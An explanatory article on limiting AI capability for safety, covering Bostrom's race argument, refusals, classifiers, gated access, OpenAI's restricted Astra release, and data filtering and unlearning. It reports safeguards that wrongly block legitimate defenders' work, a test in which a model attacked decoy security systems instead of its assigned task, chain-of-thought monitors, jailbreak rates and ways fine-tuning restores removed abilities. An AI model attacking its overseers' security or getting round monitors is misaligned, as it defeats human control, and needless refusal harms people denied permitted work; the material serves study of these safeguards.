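# Making AI Safer by Making It Less Capable, and Whether Competition and Open Release Allow It

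## The argument that a safer but weaker AI needs a lead over its rivals

Capability limits are safety measures that make an artificial intelligence (AI) system less able, or less able for some of its users. For example, a developer can remove what a model knows about dangerous viruses, block requests on the subject, allow only approved users to make them, or make the whole system run more slowly. A system with such a limit usually performs worse, costs more money or takes more time than the same system without it. This disadvantage is usually called the safety tax.

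In 2016 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, argued that a developer far ahead of its rivals can get by with a safer but weaker system for a while, but that a developer in a close race may not be able to. He also argued that openness about AI research makes races closer.

### Training, weights and release

Today's leading models are neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple connected computing units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. Training means running examples through the network and adjusting the weights to reduce its mistakes. The model's abilities are stored in the trained weights rather than written by programmers, and anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model.

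The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than a hundred independent experts, reports that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage, pre-training, trains a model on billions or trillions of examples and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Fine-tuning, further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, needs much less computing. Developers use it to improve a model at a particular job, such as reading medical scans, and to make the model refuse harmful requests.

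Developers differ in how much of a trained model they release. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, such as a chat application or an interface that lets other programs send it requests. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model, but they don't release the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code.

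The frontier is the highest capability any developer has reached at a given time. A developer's lead is the time until its nearest rival reaches the capability the developer has now. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured a related gap, the number of days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. One closed developer's lead over another can be shorter than these gaps between open-weight models and the closed frontier.

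### Bostrom's premises

The argument first appeared in a technical report, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, in which Bostrom (2016) asked whether it is good for the world that AI developers share their work. *Global Policy* published the paper in May 2017, with almost the same wording in the passages that matter here. At the time, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their research at conferences and gave away some of their software, and the newly founded OpenAI had put openness into its name. *Should AI Be Open*, an essay on the Future of Life Institute's website, expressed a similar worry through two imaginary researchers. The careful Dr. Good holds back for years to run tests, and the careless Dr. Amoral, who can read the basic principles she has published, finishes first.

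Bostrom was thinking of superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than people, and he divided the difficulties into two. The control problem is how to design an AI system that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get those whom such a system empowers to use it for the common good. The argument about handicaps belongs to the control problem. It has three premises:

1. Some methods of making an AI system safe also make it slower or less able.
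2. In a close race, a developer that accepts this handicap alone may forfeit its lead to a less careful developer.
3. Openness about code and science narrows the gaps between developers.

Openness can therefore remove the option of using such methods. Bostrom's name for them is performance-handicapping safety.

He states the first premise as a supposition and does not estimate how likely it is. In his example, a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, so a job that takes the unsafe system an hour would take the safe one a little over four days. He also considers that safety might require developers to limit what the system can do, and that ethical constraints might rule out some kinds of useful computation.

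The second premise holds only if one developer accepts the handicap alone. If every developer ran its systems a hundred times slower, nobody would lose ground. A developer that did so alone might lose first place to a rival, and possibly also the ability to influence what happens afterwards. Bostrom thinks that having more developers near the frontier would make it harder for them to agree on restraint, and he expects a large enough pool to include at least one team that will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

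The probability that at least one rival is willing to go ahead rises quickly with the number of rivals. Suppose each of *m* rivals independently has a probability *c* of being willing. The probability that at least one is willing is then 1 − (1 − *c*)^*m*. If *c* is 10%, this is 27% for three rivals and 88% for twenty. This calculation is not in Bostrom's paper, and real developers' choices are not independent, because they watch and copy one another. But the probability still rises with the number of rivals, as Bostrom describes.

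Bostrom's example of a less competitive situation is a large coalition with a sizeable advantage in technology or computing power. Such a coalition might be able to run a less efficient system and still stay ahead, even if its lead came from computing power rather than better ideas.

### Why openness would narrow the gaps

Bostrom defines openness as releasing all relevant source code and platforms, continuously and as soon as practicable, and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. If developers all have the same algorithms, or even the same code, they can differ mainly in their computing power and data. Other advantages, such as a discovery known to only one laboratory, disappear, so more developers should be able to work close to the frontier.

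In slides for a January 2017 talk, *Interactions Between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, Bostrom gave rough numbers for how openness affects the gap between the leading developer and the nearest follower. The gap might be a couple of years when openness is low and a few months when it is high, and it would be zero in the limiting case of maximal openness. He put question marks after the first two figures, which are guesses meant to show the direction of the effect.

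A simple mathematical model in a note to the 2017 paper helps explain how secrecy can widen the gaps between developers. Suppose that building an AI takes *k* key ideas, and that each researcher finds any given idea at random at a rate of *r* per year. A lone researcher who works for *y* years finds any given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all of them with probability *p*^*k*. In the same time, a team of *n* researchers who share their findings finds any given idea with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*), and all of them with probability *q*^*k*. The team is therefore (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely as the lone researcher to find all the ideas.

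If *ry* = 0.1 and the team has ten members, the ratio *q*/*p* is about 6.6. When the project needs only one idea, the team is 6.6 times as likely to succeed as a lone researcher, which is not far from its tenfold advantage in size. When the project needs five ideas and each competitor must find all of them privately, the team is about 13,000 times as likely to succeed. Publication moves the race from the second case towards the first, because competitors then have to find only the ideas that nobody has published. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic. He uses it to ask whether openness would help small groups compete with large ones, but the arithmetic is also relevant to the third premise.

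The third premise is about openness in the last stages of a race. Bostrom notes that if critical systems are still far off, what a laboratory knows today may have spread widely by the time it matters, even if the laboratory doesn't publish it. A project could therefore start open and close later. In the slides he recommends roughly this approach, with openness for now and the ability to stop sharing science and algorithms until it is safe to share them. The plan weakens one of the reasons for being open, since a developer that can close whenever it likes has not credibly promised to share the benefits of advanced AI. Bostrom also sees advantages in openness, including outside help with safety work, and he calls his conclusions tentative.

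### A handicap and a pause

A lead can also give a team time to pause. Bostrom supposes that designing, building and testing a way to control an AI takes six more months after the rest of the system is fully functional. This could happen if the control method depends on the details of the system, so that nobody can invent or install some necessary part of it until the system is highly developed. In a close race, a team that stops to do this work may lose its lead to a team that does not.

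A pause is a one-time delay. A developer with an eight-month lead can spend six months on control work and still launch two months before its nearest rival, with a system as capable as it would have been without the pause. If its lead is three months, the rival catches up halfway through the work.

A handicap reduces a system's performance for as long as it is in place. The developer may be able to launch on the first day, but with a weaker system. A rival that launches later without the handicap can overtake it immediately, even if the rival's underlying technology is somewhat behind. A developer that uses its own AI for research would also be doing that research with the weaker system, so the handicap could keep shrinking its lead.

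It is also harder to tell whether a lead will cover a handicap than whether it will cover a pause. A pause and a lead are both measured in months, so one can be subtracted from the other, but converting a hundredfold slowdown into months requires an assumption about how fast rivals improve. If speed were all that mattered, and the speed of the best systems doubled every six months, a hundredfold slowdown would equal about 6.6 doublings, or 3.3 years of progress. A developer with a smaller lead would fall behind as soon as it accepted the handicap. If progress were slower, the developer would need a longer lead. Formal models of AI races describe the relation between lead, risk and speed in more detail.

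A pause and a handicap can occur together. A developer might stop for some months to install controls and then find that the controlled system runs more slowly. Bostrom's slides list extra work after the AI is complete and an initial performance penalty as separate suppositions, and either would be dangerous if the developer had no lead over its rivals. Pacing, in which one developer or several together deliberately slow the development of more capable AI, counts as a pause, while removing a dangerous skill from a model counts as a handicap.

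Bostrom returned to the pause ten years later in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which describes a frontrunner that uses some or all of its lead for extra precautions. He finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and is unlikely to become permanent, since it ends when a competitor catches up unless the competitor agrees to stop as well. He also thinks that a pause of a given length probably improves safety most when it comes late, once developers can build the critical system but before they deploy it generally. They can then run safety tests and make final adjustments on the actual system.

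That makes the size of the lead at the end of the race especially important. Bostrom writes that strong competition leaves less room for such a pause, that it is unclear who is ahead now, and that any lead is only "a small number of months". The six months of control work in his earlier example could use up all of that lead.

### Two ways in which a lead could be enough

A handicap that lasted for ever would seem to need a lead that lasted for ever. Bostrom describes two ways around this.

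A developer might handicap its system only temporarily, running it slowly or with some abilities removed until researchers find better control methods that make safe AI as efficient as unsafe AI. Its lead would then have to last until those methods arrive. The developer may not know how long the research will take when it accepts the handicap, so it may be unable to tell whether its lead is long enough.

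Even if the trade-off between safety and efficiency turns out to be inescapable, Bostrom thinks a sufficient lead could save the situation, because the frontrunner could use the time to bring about global coordination. This coordination would have to permanently stop more efficient but less desirable AI from being launched, or from outcompeting the safer kind. It could take the form of what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single coordinated decision-making agency at the highest level. The term covers both arrangements in which many people's wishes shape the future and those in which a narrow group controls it.

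Openness makes this second route harder because it gives the frontrunner less time to reach an agreement and increases the number of parties who have to agree. Bostrom expects coordination to be easier when fewer actors have advanced AI at the start. He therefore lists a lower probability of a singleton as one effect of openness, separate from the loss of the option to accept a handicap.

### Publishing code and publishing weights

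Bostrom's definition of openness covers source code, platforms, algorithms and ideas. He also discusses openness about data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He does not discuss releasing trained weights, which is what people now usually mean when they call a model open.

Someone who downloads a model's weights can skip training, the most expensive stage, while someone who has only the code and the ideas still has to find the chips and data and train the model. Current releases often provide the model without everything needed to recreate it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the information about training data required by the standard definition of open source AI. Releasing weights can therefore spread a capability even when the developer keeps part of its method secret.

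It also raises the question of whether other people can undo a capability limit, which the three premises leave out. Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model to refuse questions about making pathogens more dangerous. If the developer keeps the weights private, it can strengthen the safeguard when users find a way around it. If it publishes the weights, anyone with the skill can fine-tune the model to answer those questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people can also remove the code that blocks harmful uses, and that the developer cannot recall the copies or make sure that users install a corrected version.

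Bostrom's argument assumes that the developer that accepts a handicap also controls the handicapped system, so the only doubt is whether competition allows it to be slower or weaker than its rivals. A developer that releases its weights may accept the full handicap and still have others restore the ability it removed. How hard it is to restore that ability depends on how the developer limited the model, and in particular on whether the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights.

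## What counts as limiting capability

A safety measure counts as a capability limit only if it reduces risk by reducing what the system can do. The comparison is with the same system without the measure, not with other systems on the market. Testing a model for three weeks before release takes time and money, but it is not a capability limit because the model can still do everything it could do before.

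Success rates make the definition more exact. Take a harmful task, such as breaking into a company's network, and a group of users. Let *s*₀ be how often these users would get the system to do the task without the measure, and *s* how often they do with it. The measure is a capability limit if *s* is lower than *s*₀ for at least one group of users and this drop is the reason for the lower risk. The measure may also lower the success rate on harmless tasks, and that loss is part of the safety tax.

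Capability limits differ in whether the ability still exists, who can use it and who can reverse the limit.

### Stunting

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used "stunting" to mean limiting a system's intellectual faculties or the information it can reach. A developer might, for example, run the system on slow hardware or give it little memory. Bostrom thought that a system stunted too little might still be clever enough to escape control, while one stunted too much would be no more useful than ordinary software. He also doubted that withholding information would work on a very intelligent system, which might infer a great deal from a few clues.

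Bostrom grouped stunting with confinement and other ways of controlling what a system can do, and contrasted these with ways of shaping its goals. Stunting weakens a whole system for everyone. Most limits on current models are narrower. They cover one subject, such as hacking or virology, and often apply only to some users.

### Kinds of capability limit

In some cases the ability is absent from the weights. A developer can leave material on a dangerous subject out of the training data, which is called data filtering, or train a finished model to lose what it has learned. Clever prompts then can't bring out the ability. The developer's own staff can't use it either, unless they keep a version of the model that still has it. Anyone who has the weights can try to restore the ability with further training.

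More often, the model has the ability and the developer blocks it, for example by training the model to refuse certain requests. Some users look for jailbreaks, prompts that get around these refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, includes a test with hacking requests designed to get past earlier models' refusals. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59% of them. Astra refused 91.5%, so about one in twelve still got through.

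Developers also use classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers. Astra's classifiers work in two stages. A fast classifier checks whether a message is about a sensitive subject, such as hacking or biology. If it is, a slower model sorts the answer into a risk category and blocks it if the category is too dangerous. For riskier uses, other classifiers check patterns of activity inside Astra while it is writing. If a pattern suggests a harmful answer is coming, the system holds back the text until a separate check has cleared or blocked it. Unlike Astra's trained refusals, which are in its weights, the classifiers are software around the model.

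Gated access blocks an ability for everyone except users the developer has approved. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two levels of access for people who defend computer systems. Daybreak Blue removes the classifiers and other safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves the model's trained refusals in place. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained further, partly to refuse less.

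OpenAI measured how often each version carried out requests for advanced hacking work, such as getting past a login check or combining several attacks. Sol carried out 1.5% of the requests with all its safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber carried out 95.0%. Removing the classifiers therefore made almost no difference for these requests as long as the trained refusals remained. Greater skill is unlikely to explain GPT-5.6-Cyber's high figure, because Sol with Daybreak Blue did better than it on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in browser software into working attacks, under the standard limit on the number of steps.

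Developers can also tighten the limits for users they distrust. OpenAI trained Astra with a stricter setting for accounts the company considers higher risk. Under this setting, Astra refuses most requests that could serve either attack or defence, including many it would accept from other users.

A developer can also hold back the whole system by running it slowly, as in Bostrom's example of a hundredfold slowdown, denying it tools such as internet access, or restricting what it may do without approval. Limits on tools and autonomy are especially important for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by taking many steps on a computer. OpenAI encourages Daybreak customers to run agents in its coding product, Codex, in a mode called auto-review instead of giving them full access. In this mode, a separate check examines any action that needs extra permissions before the agent takes it,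 and can block the action. The mode limits what the agent can do with its hacking knowledge without removing that knowledge. OpenAI recommends auto-review but does not require it, so customers can reverse this limit themselves.

### Pausing, monitoring and alignment training

Three other safety measures are easy to confuse with capability limits. One is a pause in development, which delays a system without weakening it. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

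Monitoring means checking what a system does in order to catch harmful behaviour. It takes computing power, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the amount needed to monitor Astra as significant. But a monitor that only raises an alarm doesn't remove any of the system's abilities.

Alignment training changes what a system tries to do. OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on very hard hacking exercises in a simulated environment. The environment also contained decoys, parts of the surrounding security system that a model could attack instead of solving the exercise. Without the safeguards used in its public version, Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, although it is the better hacker. OpenAI later added a caution to the system card that an absence of failures in such tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

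Refusal training is a capability limit because it denies users something they ask for. If a model refuses to write an attack program, the user goes without it, even if they had a good reason to ask. Refusal training can look like alignment training because both change a model's behaviour. But training a model to stay within its instructions is not a capability limit, since no user loses anything when the model leaves alone a computer that nobody told it to attack.

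### The restricted release of Astra

OpenAI combined several of these measures when it released Astra. In August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model. Axios reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which safeguards its models need. No earlier OpenAI model had reached this level. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

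In one laboratory test, Astra spent 29 hours finding unknown flaws in a widely used browser and building an attack that broke out of the browser's protections. OpenAI's experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official version. The security company Irregular also tested Astra and saw it find and exploit unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

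Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI would at first reserve the model's most advanced hacking features for a small group of testers. OpenAI did not name these testers in *Path to Astra*. The company planned to extend access to defenders later through Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI released the rest of the model faster. When Astra came out on 3 September, organisations in the Daybreak programme got access first, and OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The Daybreak organisations started with the full set of safeguards, so their early access did not include all of Astra's hacking abilities.

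OpenAI's tests indicate how much ability the safeguards withheld. One set of tasks was to write proof-of-concept exploits, small programs that show an attacker could use a particular flaw. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks in its default configuration and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For red-teaming, in which defenders stage a practice attack on a system, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. In the notation used above, *s* is 2.4% for ordinary users who want an exploit, and *s*₀ is at least 92%, since Daybreak Blue does not remove every safeguard. OpenAI also found that Astra with Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5% of the advanced requests that GPT-5.6-Cyber had mostly carried out.

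Defenders have legitimate uses for both tasks. They write proof-of-concept exploits to check whether a flaw is dangerous and to decide which flaws to fix first. Finding, analysing and repairing flaws is less of a problem, and Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that ordinary users could have Astra review code for security. But a defender without special access may find a flaw with Astra and be unable to use Astra to test how serious it is. OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions would prevent some legitimate defensive work. Its researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that the same abilities could make attackers more effective if the company released them without appropriate safeguards.

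The burden falls mainly on defenders outside the programme. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) had already reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across leading models. Getting access also takes some effort. OpenAI verifies applicants' identities, restricts what they may use the models for and monitors their use. From September it required individual accounts to have hardware security keys, physical devices that make an account harder to steal. This is sensible, because someone who takes over an approved account also gets its access. On the day of the release, OpenAI promised $1 billion for subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). The money is for defenders of essential services, so it does less for a small software firm.

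OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could also slow, pause or stop legitimate work that they wrongly flag as misuse or as unauthorised behaviour by the model. This could affect long-running agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user might be able to review the action and continue, but in programs that use Astra through OpenAI's developer interface, the task stops. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch and said it would keep adjusting them.

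Its previous model had a similar problem. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reported that Sol's safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those of earlier models, but that they could also hinder harmless users. The company let those users retry their requests on a less capable model, which might give a worse answer.

### Mythos Preview and Trusted Access for Cyber

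Five months before Astra, another leading developer, Anthropic, limited access to an entire new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies because it feared the model's hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Axios reported that no AI company had previously restricted a new model this way.

The restrictions on Mythos and Astra covered different things, although Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) likened the two releases. Companies not on Anthropic's list could not use Mythos Preview at all, even to summarise a contract. After the first few days, OpenAI's restrictions on Astra mostly applied to hacking.

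Restricting the whole model to approved customers helps safety because the developer doesn't need to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and outsiders can't jailbreak the model without access to it. But the developer gives up sales to everyone else, including customers with no interest in hacking. With Astra, OpenAI could sell the rest of the model's abilities widely, but it had to rely on refusals and classifiers to block the dangerous ones.

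OpenAI's programme for approved users, which began as a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, also predated Astra. On 14 April 2026, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported. The company also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model fine-tuned to be more permissive about security work. OpenAI now also calls this kind of access Daybreak access. A parallel programme helps approved life-science organisations with biological research that could be misused.

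A gate's effect depends heavily on how many users the developer approves. If it approves only a few companies, the ability stays rare, but most defenders have to do without it. Approving thousands of users helps many more defenders, but it also gives attackers more accounts to steal and the developer more people to check. OpenAI has used both approaches. In November 2026 it introduced a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that the model would at first be available only to a small number of approved customers.

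### Hard cases

Suppose a developer finishes a powerful model, decides it is too dangerous to release and keeps it for its own staff. This is gated access with a very short list of users, so it counts as a capability limit for everyone except the staff, who have the full model. The developer can still release the model whenever it likes.

This affects Bostrom's argument. A developer that keeps a model internal gives up sales but can still use the model to write code and do research, so it need not fall behind technically, at least until the lost income reduces its spending on chips and staff. A developer that removes an ability from the only copy of its model also loses its own use of that ability.

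Keeping a model internal also does little to prevent harm the model might cause inside the company. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a model as capable as Astra even before outsiders can use it. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of Astra, tightened control over who could access them and monitored all of Astra's tool use. It also restricted Astra's use for an initial period before making it more widely available to staff as a coding agent. The encryption and monitoring did not change Astra's abilities. The initial restriction was a capability limit because it temporarily kept some staff from using those abilities.

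A monitor that wrongly halts tasks is harder to classify. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised behaviour runs alongside Astra and checks both its actions and its chain of thought, the working notes the model writes before and during a task. In many cases the monitor can pause or end the task when it finds a serious problem. For some requests made through the developer interface, it can only send an alert, because it cannot link the separate requests into one continuous task. It is purely a monitor in those cases, but where it can stop a task it also limits Astra's autonomy, because Astra can no longer finish every action it starts.

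When the monitor halts a harmless task by mistake, the user loses work with no gain in safety. The false alarm is therefore part of the safety tax on the capability limit, rather than a limit itself. Some users can review the action and let the task continue, while others have to start again.

A small model that a company sells because it is cheap is not under a capability limit, even if it can do little. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper alternative to Astra, and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's fastest and most cost-efficient model, to the Astra family. Luna's lower cost is a commercial advantage, and OpenAI is not withholding a stronger version of it. But the safeguards OpenAI added to Luna are capability limits, because without them Luna would do more for some users.

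The developer's reasons can change the answer, however. If a company had a strong model ready but considered it too dangerous and released only a small one instead, the decision to withhold the strong model would be the capability limit. Outsiders may be unable to tell this from an ordinary commercial decision.

The table below compares the kinds of capability limit. A developer that combines several must reverse each one to restore the full ability.

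| Kind of limit | Does the ability still exist? | Who can use it? | Who can reverse the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability absent from the weights | No, if the removal worked | Nobody | The developer, or anyone else with the weights, by training the ability back in |
| Trained refusals | Yes | Users who find a jailbreak | The developer, or anyone else with the weights, by further training |
| Classifiers | Yes | Users whose requests and answers pass the screening | The developer, by switching them off; anyone with the weights can run the model without them |
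| Gated access | Yes | Approved users and the developer's own staff | The developer, by approving more users |
| Slower system | Yes, but tasks take longer | All users, at the lower speed | Whoever controls the hardware and the settings |
| Fewer tools or less autonomy | Yes, but the system cannot act on all of it | All users, for tasks that the remaining tools and permissions allow | Whoever runs the system, and in some products the user |

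## Removing a dangerous ability from the model itself

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token, and its loss measures the error in those predictions. A lower loss on medical papers, for example, means the model predicts their text better.

A developer can filter a subject out of the training data, make a finished model forget it, or train the model during pre-training to be bad at predicting text about it. Most experiments use harmless stand-ins, such as medicine or a programming language, because researchers avoid training on hazardous material and small models are too weak to show dangerous abilities.

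For open-weight models, the most important measure is tamper resistance, which is how much further training it takes to bring the ability back. No method can make restoring the ability impossible, because anyone with enough computing power could train a new model on the missing subject.

### Filtering whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns, mostly weights) so that the models would lack knowledge related to biological weapons. First they had another language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A simple program then searched the training data for these terms. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training set. In the full procedure, a small classifier read the remaining documents and separated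 the worrying ones from ordinary biology. The full procedure used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training.

The team's strictest filter discarded every document with two or more listed terms, without using the classifier. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main part of pre-training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A weaker filter used the classifier in the final phase and removed about 5% of the documents there.

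O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge related to biological threats. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which the models could not compare the possible answers, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The team saw no loss in unrelated abilities, such as common-sense reasoning.

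The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking, for example, scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up. Even fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly undid it, but the same fine-tuning did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

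Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a fine-tuning run of ten thousand steps costs about $50 in rented computing time. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. If good text on a subject is hard to find, collecting it could be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computing time.

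O'Brien and colleagues also tried to do more than keep models ignorant of biological threats, by training them on false information about the subject. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

### Filtering single tokens

Useful documents can contain short dangerous passages. A filter that discards the whole document deprives the model of the useful part, but the model may learn from the dangerous passage if the document is kept. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases quoted in English web pages, for example.

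Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. Their classifier had to read the text on both sides of a token, since a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. To get training examples for the classifier, they looked inside an existing model for patterns of activity that respond to medical text.

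Rathi and Radford tested two ways of using the classifier's labels. In the first, they left the medical tokens in the training text but did not train the model to predict them. In the second, they replaced each medical token with a blank marker. The second method was more effective.

They expressed the effect as a compute slowdown, which is the computing power used to train the filtered model divided by the power an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss (prediction error) on medical text. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with blanked tokens. The slowdown doesn't measure how much computing power an attacker would need to restore the ability, because the attacker starts from a model that has already learned language and much else.

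On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology but had no visible effect on less related subjects. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest models on medical papers, the model with blanked tokens needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model as did a model that had learned medicine and then gone through unlearning.

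After refusal training, the models with blanked tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered other questions. This suggests that token filtering need not make a model harder to control, even though it removes knowledge the model might need to recognise and refuse questions on a subject. With document filtering, the model refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think that token filtering helps because the model can tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. The token-filtered model was worse at distinguishing two medical specialities, so a developer could not easily train it to discuss one and refuse the other.

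### Suppressing a subject during pre-training

A filter removes text but does not train the model to do badly on the subject. The filter misses some relevant text, and the model may work out more from related subjects. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) added active suppression, using some of the removed text as negative examples.

In simplified form, an ordinary training step makes the model better at predicting permitted text by changing the weights *θ* to *θ* − *η*∇*L*(*θ*). Here *L* is the loss on that text, ∇*L* is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and *η* sets the size of the step. A suppression step changes the weights to *θ* + *cη*∇*L*_F(*θ*), where *L*_F is the loss on the removed text and *c* sets the strength of the suppression. This raises the loss on the removed text, so the model gets worse at predicting the forbidden subject.

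Glarou and Jaggi again used medicine as the forbidden subject. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training tokens, and took their negative examples from the most medical quarter of the removed documents. They made one suppression step after every 50 ordinary steps. They then fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, until its loss on such papers matched an unfiltered model's. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

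| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression raised the requirement to more than 20 times that of document filtering alone. It slightly reduced performance elsewhere. Loss on general text was almost the same as without filtering, while loss on biology questions rose by 0.59, compared with 0.44 after document filtering alone. Loss on medical questions rose by 4.09.

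These are still small amounts of text. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, and 2.09 million tokens is 0.01% of the model's pre-training data. Every model in the experiment eventually matched the unfiltered one.

Deep Ignorance's filtered models seem far more resistant than this, but the two tests measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested models with questions about biological threats, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical papers. A model can probably get better at predicting such papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, before it has learned much medicine. Glarou and Jaggi also tested models with medical questions, after an attack about eight times as long as the one that brought the largest suppressed model level on medical papers. The suppressed model still did worse on the questions than the model with document filtering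 alone, but no longer worse than the one with token filtering.

A variant of the experiment shows why a model's performance before tampering can be misleading. Training programs use a running record of recent steps to help set the next ones. When ordinary training and suppression shared this record, the models became far worse at medicine, but nearly all of the extra damage disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Sharing the record also made the models much worse at biology.

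### Unlearning after training

Developers can apply unlearning to a finished model after tests find a dangerous ability, without repeating the pre-training. A common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), fine-tunes the model so that text on the unwanted subject produces meaningless internal activity, while activity on other text changes as little as possible.

In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026), Proud and Fram of the AI company Reflection looked for a method of this kind that could remove an ability, withstand tampering and leave related skills intact. They tested several on public models with 67 million to 8 billion parameters, and none met all three requirements.

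In one series of experiments, researchers tried to make an 8-billion-parameter model worse at programming in Perl without hurting its Python or Bash. When they edited all 36 of its layers, the damage came too suddenly to control. In one run, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps. In other runs, the model lost too much of its ability in Bash before it had lost enough in Perl. Including Bash in the material to be preserved did not solve the problem.

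Editing only one layer did less damage to the model's other abilities. In all five runs, Proud and Fram could stop when the model had lost about half of its Perl performance but little else. But fine-tuning on eight examples then restored at least half of what each model had lost.

Some knowledge was accessible even without fine-tuning. In a set of geography tests, the deepest edits harmed other abilities more than Proud and Fram were willing to accept, and made the models much worse at ranking the correct completion of a sentence. Yet when the researchers had the models judge possible answers one by one with yes or no, the correct answer ranked highest for every fact they tested. A developer that tests an edited model with only one kind of question may therefore think it has removed knowledge that is still there.

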